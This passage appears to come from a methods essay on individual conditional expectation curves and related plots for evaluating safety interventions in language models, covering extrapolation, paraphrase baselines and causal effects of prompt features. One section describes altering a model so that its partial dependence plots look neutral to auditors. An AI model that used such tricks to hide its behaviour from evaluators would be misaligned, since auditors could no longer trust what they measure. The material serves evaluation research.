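The results on harmless prompts support the same conclusion. If the grader's reaction to the new style of answer caused the whole 5.5-point rise on those prompts, subtracting it would reduce the Korean rise on harmful prompts from 12.7 to 7.2 points (interval 2.0 to 12.4). For Chinese, the rise is larger on harmless prompts than on harmful ones, so the grader's reaction could account for the entire rise on harmful prompts. But this check is rough, because the harmless prompts look dangerous by design, nobody read the answers to them, and a model that refuses less will answer more of them.

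Flags on harmless prompts rose in both Korean and English, but the two rises differed by only 1.7 points (interval −2.3 to +6.0), which is too little to explain the 11.8-point contrast between the languages. Subtracting that difference still leaves about 10 points. This check is the main advantage of including harmless prompts in every language, because an error that is similar in two languages largely cancels when the evaluator compares them.

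Nikkumbh and colleagues also applied fractions of the weight change from fine-tuning, as in the plots with intervention strength on the horizontal axis. These figures are for one seed.

| Weight change applied | Korean change (points) | English change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | +3.8 | −1.4 |
| One half | +5.5 | −1.4 |
| Three quarters | +9.3 | +1.0 |
| All of it | +14.1 | 0.0 |
| Random change of the same size, first draw | +0.3 | −0.3 |
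| Random change of the same size, second draw | −0.3 | −1.4 |

The Korean rise grows with the strength of the fine-tune, and random weight changes of the same size produce almost no rise, so the size of the weight change cannot explain it. At one-quarter strength, the rise averaged 4.0 points over three seeds, with no detected loss in the model's ability at its ordinary task. But after subtracting the change on harmless prompts, the interval ran from −0.2 to +6.9, so the rise at that strength could still be due to grading errors.

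Another fine-tune gives better evidence of real harm. When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained the model to summarise news in one sentence, flags on its Korean answers rose by 4.5 points for harmful prompts but did not change on average for harmless ones.

The result is less certain for a second model, Granite 4.1. The grader's rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, but its flags on harmless Korean prompts also rose by 13.1 points. Two readers found a significant rise in unsafe answers and two did not, so Nikkumbh and colleagues call the rise likely but not established.

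They count only three predictions as confirmatory, and they made many other comparisons without correcting for their number. Their intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between seeds. They have released the answers and the grader's labels for the main experiment, so others could draw a curve for each of the 291 families across the four languages. A single curve would be too coarse to interpret, because each of the three fine-tuned models gave only one answer per prompt, but groups of families could show whether the Korean rise is concentrated in particular kinds of request.

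## What goes wrong when the features of the inputs are correlated?

An ICE curve changes one feature of a case and keeps the others fixed. The altered cases look much like real ones if the features vary independently, but many resemble nothing in the data if the features are correlated. For example, a model fitted to medical records will return a prediction for a two-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms, even though the records include no such child. Evaluating a model at combinations of features that are absent or rare in the data is called extrapolation.

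### Curves through an empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate the problem with data simulated from

Y = 10X₁² + 1[X₂ ≥ 0] + noise.

The features X₁ and X₂ both lie between −1 and 1, but no case has positive values of both. Each of the other three quadrants holds a third of the cases. A random forest was fitted to 1,000 cases and used to draw the ICE curves for X₁. The curves for cases with positive X₂ continue past X₁ = 0, where there are no such cases, and rise roughly in proportion to X₁².

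The forest presumably learned that rise from the cases with negative X₂ and applied it to the rest. The rise matches the formula, but the data could not have shown this. A formula that kept Y at 1 throughout the empty quadrant could have produced the same 1,000 cases, and therefore the same forest and curves. A different learning method would probably have extrapolated differently.

The dots that mark each case's actual value of x show where the curves have no data to support them. When Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by the sign of X₂, the curves for positive X₂ had no dots to the right of zero. The dots also reveal extrapolation in some of their plots of real data. In the wine plot, the curves for many of the weaker wines turn upward at higher pH, but the upturn contains no data, and the model probably carried it over from the stronger wines. In the diabetes plot, the largest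 rises in predicted risk with skin-fold thickness are mainly in the curves for younger people, and these rises are also extrapolations.

Dots help less when the reader doesn't know which feature to colour by. If the simulated plot were drawn in a single colour, it would have dots along the whole axis, because the cases with negative X₂ cover it. If several features together define the empty region, colouring by one feature at a time may not reveal it.

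Other tools for explaining models have the same problem. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, ignore correlations between features by default when combining their values.

### Accumulated local effects

Averaging the curves into a partial dependence curve doesn't remove the extrapolation. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) simulated 200 cases in which two features were nearly equal, with Y = X₁ + X₂², and fitted a decision tree. Computing partial dependence at X₁ = 0.2 means setting X₁ to 0.2 even in cases where X₂ is 0.8. The tree has no data there, so its prediction is based on cases from elsewhere. If both features are about 0.8 in those cases, it predicts 1.44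 instead of the true 0.84. The partial dependence curve was much too high at low values of X₁. Apley also fitted neural networks to 50 fresh datasets with some noise added, and many of the resulting partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

An obvious alternative is to average the model's output over only those cases whose actual X₁ is close to 0.2. This avoids extrapolation but mixes up the two features, since cases with a larger X₁ also have a larger X₂. Apley's solution is to average changes in the output instead of the output itself. Write f′(z, c) for the slope of f with respect to x at x = z. The accumulated local effect is

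ALE(x) = ∫ E[f′(z, c) | x = z] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x, and the constant makes the curve average zero over the data. At each z, the expectation covers only cases whose actual value is z, so the model never has to extrapolate far.

To estimate this, we divide the axis into intervals with ends z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. We move each case to the two ends of its interval, take the difference in output, average the differences within each interval, and add up the averages from left to right. Here is the calculation for four invented cases, with f = x + c² and intervals 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.

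| Case | x | c | Output at lower end | Output at upper end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 1.36 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.31 | 1.81 | 0.5 |

The average difference is 0.5 in both intervals, so before centring the curve goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Its slope of 1 is correct, because taking differences within a case cancels c². Comparing mean outputs instead gives the wrong slope. The mean output rises by 1, from 0.335 for A and B to 1.335 for C and D, while the mean of x rises by only 0.5. That suggests a slope of 2, because c rises along with x.

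The method also needs fewer model runs. It runs the model twice per case, however many intervals there are, whereas a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 25 times as many runs. In the severity design with 200 base prompts, an evaluator would write each prompt at two neighbouring levels instead of five and need 16,000 answers instead of 40,000. The edits would also be smaller, and the edited prompts would be more likely to resemble real ones.

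With accumulated local effects, the evaluator loses the individual curves, because each case contributes only a short segment and the average joins segments from different cases. Opposite effects can therefore cancel, as they do in partial dependence. In the earlier simulation, where half the cases have a slope of +5 and half a slope of −5, the accumulated local effect is flat. Correlation can also give the curve a shape that no case has. For f = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ, every ICE curve is a straight line and the partial dependence curve is flat, but the accumulated local effect is ρ(x₁² − 1), a parabola. Apley considers it unclear which of the two averages is more meaningful, and warns against reading either without the interaction.

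An evaluator could keep some of the individual detail by plotting the segments before averaging them. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) adds up individual local effects along paths through the feature space, which again gives a collection of curves, and uses the variance of these curves to score a feature's importance. But each curve belongs to a path, so it can't be read as the response of a particular case.

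### Groups with less correlation

Another fix keeps the curves but draws them only where similar cases exist. In *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2023) train a decision tree to predict the plotted feature x from the other features. The tree splits the data into groups within which x should depend less on the other features. They then draw a separate partial dependence curve for each group, covering only the range of x observed in that group.

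The same rule works for ICE curves. In the empty-quadrant simulation, one split at X₂ = 0 is enough. The curves for negative X₂ run from −1 to 1, and those for positive X₂ stop at 0, where their data end. REPID, by contrast, groups curves by shape, so a difference between curves that appears only in a region with no data can affect its splits.

Grouping also helps separate a feature's own effect from the effects of features correlated with it. Molnar and colleagues simulated two features, X₁ and X₂, with a correlation of about 0.72, and an outcome that depends only on X₁. Averaging the output over cases with similar X₂ gave a rising curve, as if X₂ mattered. The curves within groups were flat but at different heights, which correctly shows that the rise came from X₁.

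Splitting the data into groups only partly solves the problem when the dependence is smooth. With two normally distributed features whose correlation is 0.9, splitting greatly reduced the extrapolation, but the features remained correlated within every group. More splits would reduce the extrapolation further, but would also make the groups smaller and the curves noisier. Molnar and colleagues set a minimum of 30 cases per group, so 200 base prompts could form at most six groups.

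The approach did worst when x depended on many features at once. In tests of a related score for feature importance, this was the only setting where other methods consistently did better. This is worrying for text, because a prompt's length, vocabulary, tone and topic probably all depend on one another. Molnar and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion to highlight the parts of each ICE curve where the combination of features is likely. This keeps every curve, but it requires estimating how likely each combination is.

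A tree built to separate correlated features may leave strong interactions inside its groups, and a tree built to separate interactions may leave correlated features inside its groups. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that can target either problem. Its example is f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₂ and X₃ are each either −1 or 1, and X₄ tends to be higher when X₃ is. Splitting on X₂ resolves the interaction, giving a slope for X₁ of +3 in one group and −3 in the other. Splitting on X₃ removes the dependence between X₃ and X₄, but doing both requires four groups.

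### What "holding the rest fixed" means

Even when the combination of features is realistic, an ICE curve may not measure the effect we want, because it leaves out any effect that x has through other features, as with distance in the Boston housing data. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) shows that ICE curves are identical to what causal researchers call natural direct effects.

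In the example, parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S. Without noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². The table follows one case that starts at P = 0.

| Income P | Salary, funding held at 0 | Salary, funding allowed to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1.5 | −2.25 | +4.5 |

A perfect model of salaries would produce the middle column as its ICE curve. Anyone who used that curve to predict what happens when parents earn more would get the sign wrong. A fitted model can also get the curve itself wrong. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on such data, and its curve for income rose with funding held fixed, although the true direct effect is negative. Income and funding were closely related in the data, so the forest had few examples of one changing without the other.

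A causal dependence plot starts from an assumed causal model of the features. For each value of x, the causal model determines how the other features respond, and the black-box model is then run on the resulting feature values. This gives a curve for the total effect, and similar steps isolate the part of that effect that passes through other features. The curves depend on the assumed causal model, so if two causal models are plausible, Loftus and colleagues draw the range of curves between them.

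For prompts, the difference matters most when users adapt. Suppose people who want something more dangerous also tend to add a cover story, such as a claim to be a teacher. In an invented example, raising severity alone increases an intervention's effect by 40 points, and the accompanying cover stories reduce it by 25. The ICE-style effect curve shows the 40-point increase, but a developer who wants to know how much more the intervention does against the dangerous requests people really send needs the total increase of 15 points.

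Some features can't be held fixed, even in principle, while another changes. Loftus and colleagues mention population, GDP and GDP per capita, where any two determine the third. A prompt's word count, sentence count and average sentence length are related in the same way. A single edit to a text can also change many other features.

### A model altered to look harmless

Extrapolation also lets a dishonest developer manipulate the plots. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, altered models so that their partial dependence plots looked neutral while their predictions for real people stayed almost the same. The altered model uses a classifier to detect whether an input resembles the real data. If it does, the model returns its original prediction, but if it looks like an artificial combination of the kind a plot creates, the model returns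 a value chosen to bring the average to the desired level.

Suppose that at age 70, 60% of the inputs behind the plot look real and have an average predicted risk of 0.30, and the developer wants the plot to show 0.20. The artificial inputs then have to return 0.05, because

0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

Real 70-year-olds still get a predicted risk of 0.30.

Xin and colleagues tested this on about 100,000 French car-insurance records and on COMPAS, a dataset of fewer than 6,000 people in Florida often used to study predictions of reoffending. In the insurance data, drivers' age had a correlation of 0.92 with years since getting a licence, so artificial combinations were easy to spot. A single altered model flattened the plots for both age and vehicle value. In COMPAS, the strongest correlation between age and any other feature was only −0.58, but the method still flattened the plots for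 age and race.

Several weak correlations can be enough to make the plots misleading. In a simulation with six features and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the altered model kept 92% of the original predictions. Its plots made a feature with a real effect look almost irrelevant and showed a rising curve for one with no effect, although some curvature remained. Treating more inputs as artificial makes the plot more convincing but changes more predictions for real people.

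ICE curves offer some protection, because the false average depends on the model returning values far from the rest for some inputs, and these values show up as strange jumps in individual curves. In the COMPAS example, a plot of all the curves helped reveal the manipulation. Adding only the curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less of it, which is a reason not to replace the individual curves with a summary band. Xin and colleagues warn that a more careful attacker might be able to make the jumps less visible, and they advise against using partial dependence plots to establish that a model is fair. Their attack assumes that the auditor cannot inspect the code, and an outside tester with black-box access to a language model cannot do so either.

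Something similar could happen with a language model even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a guardrail blocks text that looks machine-written, and the evaluator uses a program to write the more severe versions of each prompt. The effect curves would rise with severity even if severity itself had no effect on the guardrail. To check for this, the evaluator can collect real prompts at each level of severity and compare the guardrail's effect on them with its effect on the program-written versions.

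### Prompts that nobody sends

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that methods that extrapolate still give insight into the model's mechanism. For instance, the forest's curves through the empty quadrant correctly describe the forest. Likewise, a language model's refusal rate on a strange prompt measures its actual behaviour. But the average may give strange prompts far more weight than they have in use. Suppose an intervention's effect depends on a request's severity and on whether its wording is plain or technical.

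| Invented data | Share of real prompts | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity, plain wording | 45% | 0 |
| Low severity, technical wording | 5% | +5 |
| High severity, plain wording | 5% | +40 |
| High severity, technical wording | 45% | +5 |

Half of all prompts use plain wording. The average effect curve rises from 2.5 to 22.5 points because it sets every prompt first to low severity and then to high. Among real high-severity prompts, the average effect is only 8.5 points, because 90% of them use technical wording. The individual curves show why the two averages differ. Curves for plain prompts climb from 0 to 40, and those for technical prompts stay level at 5, but only one plain curve in ten has the dot marking its prompt's actual severity at the high end.

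Whether rare combinations should get less weight depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To estimate how many ordinary users will meet an unnecessary refusal, the evaluator should weight prompts by how often people send them. But someone trying to get around a safeguard will look for combinations where it fails, whether or not they are common. Usage can also change, so combinations that are rare now may become common. Zhu and Apley consider two features that have equal effects but move in opposite directions throughout the data. The effects cancel, so the model's output hardly varies and both features can seem unimportant, but changing either one alone changes the output.

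### Twenty features and a million combinations

Even an evaluator willing to test strange prompts can test only a tiny fraction of them. Twenty yes-or-no features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Changing one feature at a time from a single base prompt covers 21 of these, the original and 20 variants. Using 200 base prompts covers at most 4,200, or 0.4% of all combinations. Because the features are correlated, many of the remaining combinations hardly ever occur, but nobody knows in advance which of them matter.

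The gaps are a problem when an effect needs several features together. Suppose a fine-tune fails only if a request is in French, is framed as fiction and asks for numbered steps. If the base prompt has none of these features, changing one or two at a time won't reveal the failure, so all 20 single changes and all 190 pairs could look safe.

Using many base prompts helps, because some may already have two of the three features. The effect curve for language shows the failure in any base prompt that is framed as fiction and asks for steps. If each of those features occurs in 10% of base prompts, independently of the other, about 2 curves in 200 will show the failure, and there is a 13% chance that none will. Two curves are easy to overlook in a crowded plot and too few for a search that requires at least 20 prompts per group. If the failure also needed a fourth, equally rare feature, the expected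 number of curves showing it would fall to 0.2.

Apley leaves effects of three or more features out of the main method because they are hard to interpret and usually weaker. That may be reasonable when predicting income or house prices, but it is riskier for safety tests because people trying to get past a safeguard can combine features on purpose.

Changing many features at once covers such combinations better. If the evaluator sets all 20 features by coin toss in each of 200 prompts, any given combination of settings for three features will appear in about 25 prompts. With 20 answers per condition, this needs 8,000 answers, the same as a simple on/off plot. There would be no curves to draw, so the evaluator would look for interactions with a regression or a tree. Many of the prompts would also be very odd, and some settings would contradict each other, such as a one-sentence prompt with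 a long cover story.

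## Can one feature of a prompt be changed while the rest stays the same?

To draw an ICE curve from a table of house prices, a researcher changes the number in one column and leaves the other columns alone. A prompt has no columns, so an evaluator who wants to vary a patient's gender, the politeness of a request or the severity of the harm it asks for has to rewrite part of the text. There are many ways to do this. A medical question, for example, can use a label, a pronoun or a first name to indicate that the patient is a woman. The rewrite can also change other features of the prompt, since a polite request is usually longer than a blunt one and uses different words. In the notation f(x, c_i), c_i stays fixed while x changes, but almost any edit to a text also changes some of c_i.

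### Many wordings of one value

Medical researchers have a similar problem with treatments. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery. A patient might do well with one surgeon and badly with another, so there is no single outcome "under surgery". They write Y(a, k) for the outcome when a patient receives treatment a in version k. The usual notation Y(a), which leaves out the version, makes sense only if

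Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′.

Treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that different wordings of the same feature value have the same effect on the outcome. For example, every polite wording of a prompt would produce the same refusal rate. The assumption can hold for one outcome and fail for another, since the choice of wording might change the length of a model's answers but not how often it refuses.

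Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the assumption. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses an argument by Hernán and Taubman that "the effect of obesity on mortality" is too vague to estimate, because losing weight through exercise may affect health differently from losing it through liposuction. The paper objects that, by this standard, epidemiologists could no longer study obesity as a cause. Politeness raises the same problem, since nobody can be polite without choosing particular words. An evaluator can measure how much the choice of words matters, and so doesn't have to settle the dispute.

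### What a paraphrase does on its own

In *Compared to What?*, Zihao Yang and colleagues swapped all the gendered words in 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Separately, they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence. An 8-billion-parameter version of the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like a serious gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

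The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the gender swap. Yang and colleagues measured the change in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. On one set of medical questions, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of a model's answers, while paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. So they asked GPT-5.2 to write paraphrases whose percentage of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's. If it failed after 50 attempts, they used the closest paraphrase that changed less text than the edit.

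Yang and colleagues then applied the method to MedPerturb, a test of the medical advice that models give. Its creators had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. The test has 100 descriptions of patients and asks three yes/no questions about each, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Yang and colleagues made four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Across the three questions, two Llama models and five measures of change, this gave 120 comparisons with the paraphrases. Only five were significant after correction for multiple tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Some of the paraphrases in those five comparisons changed less text than the colourful edits did, which makes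 a significant result more likely, though the gap was small for most patients.

Sampling noise would not have explained the original findings. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt, and in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edits changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. But in 12 of those 14, the change was not significantly larger than the change from a paraphrase. An evaluator who rules out only sampling noise can therefore mistake a model's sensitivity to wording for sensitivity to gender.

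### How far an answer moves, and in which direction

The flip rate misses changes that don't alter the final answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the model still usually answers "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore prefer measures that use the probabilities themselves, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Let P and Q be the model's probabilities for each answer before and after an edit, and let M be their average. Then

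JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if it completely reverses a certain answer. For the fall from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02.

Each prompt then has two divergences, one for the targeted edit and one for the paraphrase. The test uses the difference between them,

Δ_i = JSD(original, targeted edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase),

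and asks whether its average over all prompts is above zero. Pairing the two divergences by prompt helps because some prompts are sensitive to any edit. In simulations, the paired test detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

JSD doesn't show the direction of a change, which can reveal an effect that looks negligible from size alone. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by about 40%. The model usually gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of this size rarely changed its answer. A smaller model showed nearly the same shift. Paraphrases move some answers toward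 "professor" and others toward "nurse", so their effects largely cancel when averaged, while a consistent gender bias remains.

The null results on MedPerturb therefore don't show that the models ignore gender. A small, consistent effect can be hard to detect among larger changes caused by wording, and 100 patients is a small sample. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high. The test does detect strong effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase.

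### Does the intervention's effect depend on the feature or the wording?

The same comparison can be applied to a safety intervention. Let E_i be the intervention's effect on the refusal rate for one particular text. The evaluator measures E_i for the original prompt, for a targeted edit and for a paraphrase that changes the same amount of text, and then calculates two movements:

T_i = E_i(targeted edit) − E_i(original)

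P_i = E_i(paraphrase) − E_i(original).

Here is an invented example, in which an evaluator tests whether a safety instruction works less well on polite requests.

| Invented prompt | Refusal rate, z = 0 | Refusal rate, z = 1 | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 50% | +30 |
| Polite version | 25% | 40% | +15 |
| Paraphrase, no more polite | 10% | 52% | +42 |

This one prompt is weak evidence that politeness makes the instruction less effective. The polite version lowers the effect by 15 points, but the paraphrase raises it by 12.

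Now suppose the evaluator tests 200 prompts. The paraphrase raises the effect by 12 points on half of them and lowers it by 12 on the rest, so its average change is zero. If the polite version lowers the effect by 15 points on every prompt, its average change is −15. With 20 answers per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a 15-point difference is strong evidence that the polite versions weaken the instruction.

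If the polite version instead raises the effect by 15 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 15 on the rest, both averages are zero. An ICE plot would show lines fanning out in both directions, but the paraphrases alone would produce a similar fan, so the plot by itself doesn't show that politeness interacts with some other feature of the prompts. The mean squared movement is 15² = 225 for the polite versions and 12² = 144 for the paraphrases, so ordinary sensitivity to wording could account for 64% of the spread. To test whether the remaining 81 is real, the evaluator can average T_i² − P_i² over the prompts. Sampling noise adds about the same amount to both squares, so it cancels on average, but the estimate still has a standard error of about 86 at 20 answers per condition and about 20 at 200. Showing that politeness changes the effect differently on different prompts therefore takes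 far more data than estimating its average influence.

The paraphrases have to be run on both versions of the model, because fine-tuning can itself change how sensitive the model is to wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction, and then measured how much their performance varied across paraphrases of that instruction. Fine-tuning reduced this variation by 54–71% in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model showed no reliable change, although the result depended on the training instruction. On a shopping task, even the direction of the apparent change depended on how the answers were scored. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions in the standard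 way were often more sensitive to wording than the models they started from.

Neither paper measured refusals, so a safety fine-tune could plausibly change sensitivity to wording in either direction. If the original model refuses one wording of a request 20% of the time and another 60% of the time, and the fine-tuned model refuses both 90% of the time, the effect is +70 points for the first wording and +30 for the second. The effect depends on the wording, but only because the original model was inconsistent. Plotting each model's ordinary ICE curve beside the effect curve shows this.

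### Using several wordings

One remedy is to write several versions of each value of the feature. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* explains that if researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of losing weight and all of them improved health by a similar amount, the weight loss itself would be the likely cause. Similarly, if "please", a formal greeting and a word of thanks all weaken a safety instruction by about the same amount, politeness is probably responsible. If only "please" weakens it, the effect is probably specific to that word.

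If the wordings have different effects, their average effect can still be useful. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average result of surgery across surgeons. A developer can't choose how users phrase their requests either. But the average depends on the mix of wordings, so the evaluator should weight each wording by how often users write it.

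An evaluator can use several wordings without collecting more answers, by drawing five answers to each of four wordings instead of 20 answers to one. Suppose the choice of wording moves the effect with a standard deviation of 12 points, and sampling 20 answers per condition adds another 15.8. With one wording, the typical error for a prompt is √(12² + 15.8²), or about 20 points. With four, it is √(12²/4 + 15.8²), or about 17. Most of the extra work is in writing and checking the texts. A design with 200 base prompts and five levels of severity needs 4,000 texts instead of 1,000. Averaging over wordings can't remove a difference that they all share. If every polite version is longer than every blunt one, the evaluator can't separate politeness from length without a control, such as a blunt version with added neutral words.

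### Checking the versions

An evaluator also has to check that the edit changed the intended feature and little else. Automatic checks are easy to run but crude. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* kept a rewording if a program rated its similarity to the original at 0.60 or more out of 1 and the two texts did not share too many characters. Such a program could easily rate two questions about picking a lock as highly similar when one is about the user's own lock and the other is about a neighbour's, even though that difference may determine whether a refusal is appropriate.

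Asking a language model to rate the features also has problems. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied programs that rewrite prompts to improve a model's performance. They had GPT-4o score the prompts on 12 features, including politeness and clarity. When they compared these scores with simple measurements of the text, such as word counts, they found only 7 of the 19 correlations they expected. The programs also often changed several features at once, which made it hard to attribute a change in performance to any one feature.

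Readers who label the versions blind should rate the other features as well as the target, because a reader who rates only severity won't report that the severe versions are also ruder. At the speed of Ding and colleagues' annotators, one reader would need 40 hours for 1,000 texts, and checking agreement requires at least two readers.

### Rewriting twice

If a language model writes the edited versions, it tends to tidy the text as well. Comparing an original with its rewrite then measures the effect of the tidying along with the effect of the feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, remove this artefact by rewriting twice. The method has three steps:

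1. Ask a language model to change the feature and nothing else.
2. Ask it to change the feature back in the rewritten text.
3. Compare the two rewrites with each other, and leave the original out.

The comparison is between two rewrites, so the rewriter has tidied both texts. Reber and colleagues tested this on a reward model, which scores answers during training, by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Whether a review begins with a vowel should not affect its score. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice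 cost about $60.

The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the outcome is the same whatever the feature's value. Severity could violate both assumptions. A model that makes a request more dangerous may add hesitant or evasive wording that it doesn't add when making a request safer. A filter might also react to machine-written text only when the topic is sensitive, so the effect of that text would vary with severity and wouldn't cancel. Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average. An individual effect curve built from double rewrites can still be wrong, so the paraphrase baseline remains useful.

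### Features that belong to the request

Some features are so closely tied to the rest of the text that it is unclear what holding the rest fixed would mean. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider a researcher who wants to estimate the effect of politeness on response times from a collection of emails that can't be rewritten. The researcher needs to compare polite and rude emails that are otherwise alike. But the full text of an email determines whether it is polite, so after adjusting for that text, the probability that the email is polite is either 0 or 1. This violates the overlap assumption, which requires a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

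Their solution is to adjust for less of the text. They train a language model to predict the outcome of each email twice, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude, and adjust only for those two predictions. This is meant to keep anything else in the text that affects the outcome, such as its topic, and discard words that only signal politeness. They applied the method to complaints to a US consumer finance regulator. In the raw data, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to receive a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness raised the chance by 20 points. The uncertainty is probably larger than the method indicates, because in simulations its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 57–87% of the time.

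Adjusting for more of the text involves a trade-off. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) show in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* that a more detailed description of the rest of the text predicts the outcome better but also makes the feature easier to predict, which leaves fewer comparable texts. They distinguish a feature's isolated effect, where the rest of the text has the same distribution whether or not the feature is present, from its natural effect, which includes the effects of the features that usually accompany it. The isolated effect is not always more meaningful. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always occurs with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism without positive emotion is hard to interpret.

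An evaluator who can rewrite prompts has an advantage over the researcher with the emails, because a rude request can usually be made polite. But rewriting doesn't help when the feature is part of what the user wants. A request for help breaking into a neighbour's house can't be made harmless without changing what it asks for. A question about how locks work shares its topic but has a different purpose. An effect curve for severity therefore compares related requests, and its shape depends partly on which ones the evaluator chose.

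### Which axes come closest to a single change

Intervention strength is the easiest variable to isolate, because the prompt stays exactly the same and only the model or filter changes. Differences along a curve therefore can't come from edits to the text, though each curve still applies to only one wording of the request.

Adding a fixed sentence to every prompt isolates one feature nearly as well. The evaluator could add "I teach a course on home security" and compare it with an equally long neutral sentence, such as one about the weather. Every base prompt receives the same words, so differences between the curves can't come from differences in the edit. The result applies to that sentence, and other ways of claiming to be a teacher may have different effects.

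Some changes to a persona isolate one feature better than others. The prompts that Haq and Saldías used to state a user's identity differed only in one word ("White", "Black" or "Singaporean"), which is a small and well-controlled edit. Going from a prompt with no biography to any of these also changes the length and adds an occupation and a request for help, and going to a full biography changes even more.

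Dialect is harder to isolate, because it consists of many differences in grammar, spelling and vocabulary. Haq and Saldías edited as little as possible and checked the wording against descriptions of each dialect, but their dialect prompts also included a request for help, which the standard English control lacked. Severity is the hardest of these features to isolate, because changing it changes the request itself. Effect curves for dialect and severity can show where an intervention works differently, but the evaluator needs further tests to find which part of the edit causes the difference.
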